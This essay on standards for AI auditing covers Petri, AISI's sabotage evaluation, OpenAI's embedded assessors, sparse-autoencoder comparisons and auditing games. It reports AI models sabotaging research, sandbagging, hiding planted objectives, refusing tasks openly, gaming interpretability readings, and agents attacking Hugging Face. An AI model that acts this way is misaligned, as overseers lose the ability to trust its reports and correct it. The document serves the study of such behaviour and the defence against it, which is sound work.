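Financial supervisors have asked for explanations of models since long before chatbots. In 2011, US banking regulators told banks to have each important model challenged by informed people independent of its developers. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

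Banks have therefore begun to look at interpretability. *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a technical paper by two Barclays researchers, applies mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to language models in finance. The paper is evidence that bank staff are interested in the method, but not that any supervisor accepts it.

A bank that runs an open model such as Gemma can read the model's features with Google's dictionary, but a bank that buys access to a closed model has to rely on what the developer reports. A supervisor that required internal evidence would push banks towards the few open models with published dictionaries, or towards developers willing to supply readings from their own dictionaries. Relying on developers' readings fits poorly with the 2011 idea of independent challenge, because the developer would have built both the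 model and the dictionary used to examine it.

US credit law already has an official vocabulary for explaining decisions. A lender that turns someone down has to be able to give the main reasons, and the regulation includes a sample form with a checklist of possible reasons, such as length of employment. The lender can write in a different reason, but ticking a printed one is easier. When a statistical model makes the decision, the lender has to translate the model's calculation into reasons the applicant can understand, and the checklist is an obvious source.

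A supervisor could do something similar for language models by publishing a form that lists internal concepts to check. It might also do so by accident. If it accepted one bank's report based on a particular dictionary, other banks would have a good reason to use the same dictionary, even if no rule mentioned it, because they would know that a report based on it had passed.

### Petri, from Anthropic to the UK government

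Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* explains that the name stands for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions and that the program runs on Inspect, a testing framework that AISI created. AISI, a government body, later adopted the tool that its own software had helped Anthropic build.

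Petri uses an auditor model, a target model and a judge model. A researcher writes a short description of a situation to test, and the auditor acts it out by writing messages from imaginary users and inventing the results of any software tools the target tries to use. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. The judge scores the finished transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* reports that, for the launch, researchers ran 111 such descriptions on 14 leading models and found examples of deception and attempts to undermine oversight.

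Petri evaluates a model's behaviour, not its activations. It is a good precedent for how a developer's tool can spread, but it can't show whether the label on an internal feature is accurate.

Petri has its own vocabulary. The default scores listed in Petri's *Scorer* documentation include "concerning", "needs_attention" and "disappointing". Whether a model is disappointing depends on what was expected of it, so this score depends on the standard the judge model applies. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents how to replace the defaults, but users who want to compare their results with earlier ones have a reason to keep them.

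#### What AISI did with it

AISI built an evaluation on Petri to find out whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, along with OpenAI's GPT-5. In each scenario the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to do its job badly on purpose. The researchers found no sabotage, although two of the Claude models often refused tasks openly.

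AISI modified Petri because the standard version often produced unrealistic scenes, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. AISI therefore wrote new instructions and a fixed set of tools that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, after studying the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers.

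The changes helped. Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of transcripts and judged AISI's version less like a test than standard Petri 74% of the time. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model distinguished AISI's simulations from real sessions only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognise as tests.

AISI also found that the auditor could affect the result. In some scenarios, the researchers had told it to look for misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions), and it sometimes made a harmless task look worrying. It turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about solving pupils' homework instead of teaching them, and models sometimes refused to help. The researchers removed the instruction for two of the five sets of scenarios.

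Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor in all these tests and also one of the models being tested. AISI chose it as the auditor because it performed best in early trials. A public body was therefore testing mostly Anthropic models, using a program from Anthropic, an Anthropic model as auditor and a setting that imitated an Anthropic product. Much of this makes sense for a study of how Claude might behave inside Anthropic. The arrangement would be a more serious problem if a regulator used it to rank Anthropic against its competitors, because an auditor model could be better at provoking some companies' models than others.

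#### Why Anthropic gave it away

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that also works on Inspect. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people in the industry and beyond would see its results as "neutral and credible". It compared the handover to its earlier donation of the Model Context Protocol.

By then Anthropic had used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January, and the third version, released with the handover, separated the auditor from the target so that users could adjust each one. An add-on called Dish lets researchers test a model with its real instructions and the real software around it, which addresses the realism problem that AISI had found. The third version also includes Bloom, another Anthropic tool,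 which examines one chosen behaviour in depth.

Anthropic no longer directs Petri's development after the transfer, but the choices it had already made remain, and Meridian Labs would break comparisons with past results if it changed too many of them. AISI has some protection because it can modify the code. In November 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues used an internal version of Petri to re-create a security incident without accessing the real internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

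A feature dictionary would be harder to hand over in this way. Petri works on any model that can hold a conversation, so a non-profit can run it on everyone's models. Anthropic could give away a dictionary of Claude's features, but using it would require Claude's activations, which Anthropic would still control.

It would also be harder to check. In the sabotage study, an AI judge flagged some transcripts as sabotage. People read a sample and found that every one was a false alarm, which they could do because a transcript is ordinary text. If a dictionary had flagged the same sessions because a "sabotage" feature fired, the researchers could still have read the transcripts, but a transcript with no sabotage in it would not have shown whether the feature was wrong or the model had considered sabotage without acting on it.

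### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The promise followed the news that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. On 16 November, OpenAI announced the first four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors:

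| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
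| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, no payment, one public report |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. It is a natural place to look for misbehaviour, since a model may earn rewards in ways its developer didn't intend.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gives the most detail about its contract. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will see the models' raw written reasoning, many transcripts from past training runs and tests, and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. They can use some of their own tools and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asks for and what OpenAI refuses.

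OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. It approves each member of staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which in auditing usually mean a wait before assessors can work for a company they assessed. Such rules matter most for Goodfire, which OpenAI had recently considered buying.

The limits on publication are tighter than the limits on access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version. Apollo Research has similar terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee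 only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain these limits in public as an essential part of the agreement. That right matters a lot because readers who know that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim can at least see where the evidence stops, even if they don't know what the claim was.

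Many researchers think the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet. It hopes to use what it learns to help set best practices for the industry.

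That last point is the most relevant to standards. As Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI describes the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and doesn't mention Altman's broader pledge. OpenAI's contracts with four assessors therefore now determine much of what its commitment to the government means in practice. If other companies copy those contracts, a later regulator may treat limits that OpenAI negotiated for a six-week pilot as normal.

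Goodfire's assessment is the most likely to lead to official use of an interpretability tool. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to analyse OpenAI's models, aiming to monitor training runs and fix problems. The main audience is OpenAI's staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work. But if the method proves useful, OpenAI could start to report the results in its system cards, using Goodfire's terms. Outsiders couldn't repeat the analysis because the models are closed.

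### Vocabulary that spreads through reports

Assessors and developers are also competing to define how assessments should work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. Eight days after that report, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed starting instead from specific safety claims made by developers, which assessors would try to verify or disprove. Apollo hopes other assessors and developers will adopt this design.

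Apollo is already using something like it at OpenAI. The claims it will test include that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to do so. An assessment organised this way produces clear answers, but only about the claims on the list. A problem that neither side thought to phrase as a claim is easier to miss, which is one reason Von Arx wants assessors to talk freely with employees.

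The AI Evaluator Forum has a narrower standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to report the conditions it worked under. AEF-1 covers matters such as access and independence, so it could be widely adopted without favouring anyone's account of what happens inside a model. It would belong beside the four layers described at the start, because it standardises the audit rather than the units or labels.

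Repeated reports have more influence than single ones. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR received access to several developers' most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. It wrote a confidential report for each developer, then a public one that included private information only with the developers' approval. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. Each new edition will be easier to compare with the last if METR keeps its categories the same, and a regulator that wants figures going back several years may find that only METR has them.

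System cards work in a similar way. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, for strategic deception, sabotage and in-context scheming (secretly pursuing a goal picked up from its instructions). It compared the results with those for OpenAI's recent models. Once a company has reported a category for several models in a row, leaving it out of the next card looks suspicious, so the company has a reason to keep it even if researchers have found a better one.

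Anthropic has used Petri on every new Claude model for over a year. But Petri gained 70 scenarios in January and a new structure in May, so scores with the same name in two system cards may come from rather different tests. As with a change of dictionary, running both versions of Petri on the same model would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the test.

An official writing a reporting form would probably begin with the headings companies already use, because companies could fill it in at once and would have little reason to object. "Deception" would almost certainly be on the form. Apollo measures it by what a model does in scenarios Apollo designed. Petri's judge looks for it in conversations made up by another AI model. Anthropic's dictionary has features for it that can also fire when a model is only reading about a liar. Three companies could each report a low rate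 of deception on the same form, and the official could not tell from the numbers that they had measured different things.

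## What would be gained and lost if one lab's vocabulary became the standard?

A common vocabulary would make audit reports easier to compare and save small auditors a lot of money. It would also pass one supplier's omissions and mistakes on to everyone who used it. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends partly on how good the supplier's tool is, and a tool's popularity is a poor guide to its quality. In 2025, several research groups compared sparse autoencoders, then the most popular tool in interpretability, with much simpler methods, and the simpler methods usually performed better.

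### What a common vocabulary would offer

If three companies measured deception with the same tests, features and threshold, an official could compare their figures and see whether next year's models had improved. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) offers part of this through an open list of AI risks with stable identifiers. Two auditors who tag their findings with the same identifier can show that they looked for the same problem, even if they tested for it differently. But the calibrations remain proprietary, so the auditors could still grade the same system differently.

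Small organisations would save the most. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested a new way of labelling Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. Google had already paid to train the dictionaries, so most of the experiments fit into a day on a single server, and some can run on one gaming graphics card. A small developer whose product is a modified version of Gemma could save money in the same way, and would also need only one set of tests instead of a different set for each customer or regulator.

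Researchers would also find it easier to build on one another's findings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that they couldn't be compared because their methods differed. Biologists dealt with a similar problem in 2001 by agreeing on the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once.

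A shared tool also lets critics test the same thing. If someone finds a fault in a public dictionary, all its users can learn about it, whereas a fault in a company's private dictionary may never become public. In the dispute over sparse autoencoders, for example, researchers on both sides tested the same Gemma Scope dictionaries, so later groups could work out what had gone wrong.

### How the popular tool compared with simple ones

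*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) was the first of these comparisons. It tested whether SAEs could detect a concept in a passage, and whether adding a feature's direction could steer a model, meaning make it write about the concept. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, which should have given the SAEs an advantage.

One of the rival methods needs only some activations $P$ from passages that contain the concept and some activations $N$ from passages that don't. It subtracts one average from the other:

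$$w = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x$$

The product $w \cdot x$ then measures how strongly a new activation $x$ points towards the concept. In the results below, the detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is higher for fluent, relevant answers that include the concept.

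| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Asking a model in words | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Counting words | 0.91 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE, feature chosen using examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Choosing an SAE feature by its label gave a worse detector than simply counting words. Choosing the feature with labelled examples removed most of the gap, so the dictionary often contained a useful feature that choosing by label had missed. Using labelled examples made no difference to steering.

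A month later, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether a researcher with five ordinary ways to train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, would benefit from adding SAE features. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had run on the front page. With plenty of data, the SAE probe looked like the best choice on 14 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. They also found no consistent gain in conditions that ought to favour SAEs, including very few examples and deliberately wrong labels. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising results kept disappearing once they had built a strong enough baseline.

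In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, reported that SAEs also did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. Nine months later, Google DeepMind still released the much larger Gemma Scope 2.

Defenders of SAEs had several replies. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that features steer much better when researchers choose them by their effect on the output rather than by what activates them. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's labels with the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. The features they chose this way steered about as well as a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting the model.

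Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) say in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the tests used SAEs for the wrong job, because in each one researchers already knew which concept they wanted. They argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as those that make people click on a headline. Smith and colleagues had one success of this kind when SAE features revealed that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws in their own data with simpler methods.

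Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between studies to differences in their goals, their baselines and how much labelled data each method received. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a simple direction scored 84.5 and a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. But the two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

The evidence so far suggests that SAEs are helpful for exploring a model but fairly weak at detecting risks specified in advance. A regulator with a fixed list of risk categories would mostly need to detect those risks reliably.

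### Concepts outside the dictionary

An audit can't report a feature that is missing from the dictionary. In the Google DeepMind study, no single SAE feature could separate harmful from harmless requests, even on the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse on jailbreaks outside the training data. Further training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the dictionary had discarded some of the relevant information.

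A dictionary built for several models may leave out what makes one of them unusual. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained an ordinary crosscoder on Llama and Qwen, without reserving features for each model, it found only one broad version of Qwen's Communist Party feature. It missed the narrower features about China and Llama's feature for American exceptionalism. In artificial data, where they knew the right answer, concepts unique to one model also appeared later in training than shared ones.

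Every tool leaves something out, including the private ones companies would use without a standard. Auditors can add a probe for a missing concept, and a probe did well at detecting harmful requests, but somebody first has to notice that the concept is missing. That is less likely if the standard report has a fixed set of headings and all of them are filled in.

### Training to pass the test

A developer can change a model's concept readings without changing its behaviour to match, either deliberately or by repeatedly choosing the training run with the best score. Scores for explanation quality can also be manipulated. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) cites work in which researchers inflated two common scores without changing the model's predictions or the explanations.

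A standard makes this kind of training more worthwhile, because one trick would satisfy every auditor. But without a standard, a company may not need to train against anything. Suppose five tools each have a 30% chance of giving a bad model a clean report, independently of one another. A company that tries all five and publishes the best result would get a clean report

$$1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$$

or 83% of the time. A standard tool would keep the figure at 30% unless the company learned to beat it. Credit ratings suggest that companies do learn.

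### The originator's advantages

If one lab's vocabulary became the standard, its rivals would have to translate their models into it, but that lab would not. To connect Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed 100 million matched pairs of activations. They also needed a special method for aligning the text, because the two models split it into different tokens. Someone would have to repeat this work for each new model. The translation can also be imprecise. Of the 131,072 features in their dictionary, the closest to Llama's direction for flattery had a cosine similarity of only 0.38, an angle of about 68 degrees. A mixture of features still translated the direction successfully, but a report that named only the nearest feature would have been misleading.

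The originating lab's models also attract more research. Wu and colleagues chose Gemma partly because it already had SAEs. As a result, more people find ways to use the tools on Gemma, and more people find problems. Most of the negative results in 2025 concerned Google's own dictionaries, while companies that had published none avoided that embarrassment.

Labels give the originating lab a less obvious kind of influence. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. An auditor who relied on them would find it easier to search for the word "password" than for a plan to steal a password. Human labels are also biased, since Stack Exchange tags reflect the topics its users discuss, such as baseball, and are unlikely to include "concealing a mistake from a supervisor".

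Labels can also sound precise and still be wrong. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes an SAE for short stories. An AI model gave its features labels such as "domestic subversion via intimate voice", and a judge model scored how well each story fitted each label. For eleven of the twelve features tested, the correlation between that score and the feature's activity was between 0 and 0.11, so the labels were nearly useless as descriptions.

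Labels are at least cheap to replace, as Jørgensen and Hansen showed, as long as few reports depend on the old ones.

### Errors that every auditor shares

Suppose a tool misses 5% of dangerous behaviours. If a hundred auditors run it in the same way, they all miss the same 5%. If three auditors instead use three different tools, each of which misses 5%, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a given behaviour is

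$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

or 0.0125%. Out of 10,000 dangerous behaviours, one tool would miss 500 and the three together would miss about one.

Each auditor may still have a good reason to pick the most popular tool. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person who uses it and still leave everyone worse off, because its failures happen together (summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026).

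Adding more people with the same tool helps very little. If $N$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a language model make forecasts together. Copies of the same model had an error correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy working alone (70.2%).

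Tools from different companies would do better than copies, but probably not nearly as well as the 0.0125% figure implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests that overlapping training text is one cause.

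Kim and colleagues also simulated how such correlations affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the rankings were independent, $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model chosen at random, about 20% got none.

These studies measured language models' answers. Nobody has measured how often different interpretability tools make the same errors, but the tools have much in common, including public training text, AI models that write the labels, and in some cases Neuronpedia's existing labels.

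To see how much this matters, suppose a share $h$ of dangerous behaviours is invisible to all three tools, and each tool independently misses a share $r$ of the rest. Each tool still misses 5% overall, so $h + (1-h)r = 0.05$. The share that all three miss is then $h + (1-h)r^3$:

| Invisible to every tool ($h$) | One tool misses | All three miss | All three miss, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
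| 0% | 5% | 0.0125% | 1 |
| 1% | 5% | 1.01% | 101 |
| 4% | 5% | 4.00% | 400 |
| 5% | 5% | 5.00% | 500 |

Even if the tools share only a 1% blind spot, their combined result is about 80 times worse than if they were independent, though still five times better than the result from one tool.

Auditors may miss some behaviours because those behaviours are hard for any tool to detect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, which can agree more often than expected simply because some questions are harder than others. The cause doesn't change how many behaviours auditors miss, but it affects what a regulator could do about it. Encouraging more suppliers would help if the tools had all learned from the same faulty labels, but not much if the behaviour left no clear trace in the activations.

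More tools also produce more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags 2% of harmless transcripts, independently of the others, together they flag $1 - 0.98^3$, or 5.9%, and someone has to review every flagged transcript. One excellent tool could therefore be better than three mediocre ones that miss the same problems.

### When nobody can compare the results

Without a common standard, auditors may each use a different method, leaving regulators unable to compare their results. Mahale measured how serious this problem could be for circuit discovery, the kind of search used to find the grammar neurons in Llama. The test used GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Ben arrived, Ben gave a book to" with "Anna".

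An analyst has to make several choices along the way, such as how to switch off the rest of the model and how to measure success. Mahale took the options for seven such choices from published work and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind that could go into the technical documents the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations lead to statement $c$, the chance that two of them disagree is

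$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, was that the behaviour came mainly from a large circuit in the model's early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it came from a small circuit in the late layers. Two competent analysts using the same model and software could therefore write contradictory documents in good faith.

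Standardising the most influential choice, the measure of success, only reduced disagreement to 59.4%. A standards body could also easily standardise the wrong choice. The method for switching off the rest of the model strongly affected circuit size, but fixing it left disagreement at 70.1%. These figures come from one small model and one task, and the circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size. They still show that a shared vocabulary doesn't by itself produce agreement, since every statement in the study used the same vocabulary.

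How a request is presented also affects the reading. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, gave 27 public SAEs the same requests with small changes. In all 27, adding irrelevant context or changing the format altered the active features more than editing punctuation or individual words did. Two auditors with the same dictionary and labels could therefore get different readings if one of them put the request inside a form.

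Conflicts between vocabularies are easier to notice than a mistake in a shared one. An official who receives two contradictory documents knows that at least one is unreliable, whereas a hundred reports based on the same faulty dictionary would all agree. But an official who can't tell which document to believe may stop using internal evidence altogether, even when it comes from a good tool.

A regulator could reduce the confusion without adopting any lab's vocabulary, by requiring everyone to use the same prompts, settings and measure of success. But a small auditor that can't afford to train a dictionary would probably still use a large lab's, along with that lab's names for the features in it.

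## How can a shared standard stay open to correction?

A shared standard is easiest to correct if it fixes how auditors report and test their work but leaves them free to choose units and names. Six arrangements could help, and most are cheap compared with training a large model, but each leaves some harm untouched:

| Arrangement | Who could run it | Main cost | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
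| Standardise only access and file formats | A standards body | Staff time | Everyone may still use the same faulty dictionary |
| Test audit methods on planted behaviours | A public institute | Making new secret test models | Real misbehaviour may look different |
| Require two dictionaries | Auditors | A second dictionary for each model | Blind spots that both share |
| Fund public dictionaries | A research funder | Roughly $3 million a year for three open models | Closed models stay closed |
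| Move tools to a neutral steward | A non-profit | A few salaries | The originator's earlier choices |
| Add version numbers and expiry dates | A standards body | Running old and new versions together | Careless renewals |

### Standardise the format, not the findings

A common format would cover the names of hook points, the files that hold activations and dictionaries, and the facts every audit report must include. Neuronpedia's hook-point names are a ready starting point. Auditors could still use neurons, SAE features or any other representation.

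*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI regulation in general. Its "risk manifest" is a file with a version number and fixed fields, plus a table linking each field to different regulators' requirements. It also contains signed hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. A file's hash changes if anyone alters the file, so an official could confirm that two auditors used the same dictionary. Wasi and colleagues stress that this shows only that nobody changed the results after signing them, and the results may have been wrong to begin with.

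Even a format can be too rigid. The EU's INSPIRE Directive of 2007 specified how member states should share environmental data. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) recount in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* that the directive's designers had static datasets in mind, and that the Netherlands later had to build costly software to connect its air-quality systems. Similarly, an interpretability format from 2024 might have had a field for a feature's number but none for the paragraph of text an NLA produces.

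This arrangement takes little work because converting between formats is usually simple. But it doesn't make labels more accurate, and it could speed up convergence on one lab's units by making the most popular dictionary easier to use.

### Test auditors on planted behaviours

A regulator could instead test whether a method works, whatever vocabulary it uses. An examiner trains a hidden behaviour into some models, mixes them with clean ones, and gives them all to an auditor who uses the method. The method passes if the auditor finds enough of the hidden behaviours without flagging too many clean models.

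In 2025, Anthropic ran a game of this kind with four teams, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks and colleagues. Other researchers had trained a model to aim for high scores from its reward model, the system that rates answers during training, even when those scores were mistaken. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams' tools included both SAEs and searches of the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

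People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

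In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. They used four training recipes for each behaviour, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator talked to each model with the help of one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous rule.

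| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only conversation | 35.5% |
| Another AI writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Another AI writes many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit overall. They did help with one model that was biased against AI regulation, where the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with SAE features and 1 of 16 without them. But the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts when another AI wrote the prompts. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

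If regulators certified methods by performance, auditors might stop using feature dictionaries for many purposes. That would reduce the risk of lock-in to one lab's features, though most interpretability researchers would hope to reduce it another way.

It is important to compare a tool with simply asking the model, because the tool can look useful even when asking would have worked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule about one to four of ten facts. Some models learned to explain their rule honestly, some to explain a false one, and some got no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with an interpretability tool's readings, and had to predict others.

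When the explanations were honest, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. Otherwise, methods that estimate how much each fact affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

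Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the best achievable accuracy, $D$ the decisions already seen, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's readings. $X$ is a new case and $Y$ is the model's decision about it. $I$ measures how much the readings reveal about that decision beyond everything else the agent knows. If $I$ is 0.02 (measured with natural logarithms), the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If $I$ is zero, the tool can't raise accuracy at all, even if its readings look convincing.

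### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

How an examiner trains the test models can change which tools pass. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant harmless habits in models, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. They matched how often the models showed each habit, but the tools' success still varied widely. Activation oracles, which are AI models trained to answer questions about activations, identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The researchers recommend testing every tool on models made in many ways, including by imitation.

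Training can also damage a test model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, rechecked 80 of the Pando models and found that their written reasoning scored 46.7% as high for naturalness as the original model's. Retraining them with another method repaired much of the damage. The logit lens, a tool that turns activations into words by applying the model's last step early, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Wang and colleagues want examiners to check test models for normal abilities and natural outputs as well as the planted behaviour. They also suggest blending a test model's weights with the original model's to undo some of the damage.

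A more basic objection is that nobody plants the behaviours regulators worry about most. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that arose naturally. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misread it in only 1 of 30. They then asked AI agents to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs had all helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved these predictions.

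Unlike a real auditor, the agents in that study couldn't run their own experiments. Still, a regulator shouldn't certify a tool on planted behaviours alone. Adding natural ones would be cheap, since an AI investigator can explain one and test the explanation for about $1 to $2.

#### Who would set the exam?

A public body such as AISI would be a sensible examiner because it could keep the test models secret. AISI has already helped run a difficult game in which auditors had to identify models that were hiding their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that the auditors sorted only one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The two phases allowed 240 person-hours in total, which would cost $24,000 at $100 an hour, not counting the work of making the models.

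Anthropic had better results auditing models that sabotaged its work but weren't trained to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor with two hours and an AI agent's transcripts classified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A certificate should therefore cover the team and its procedure as well as the tool.

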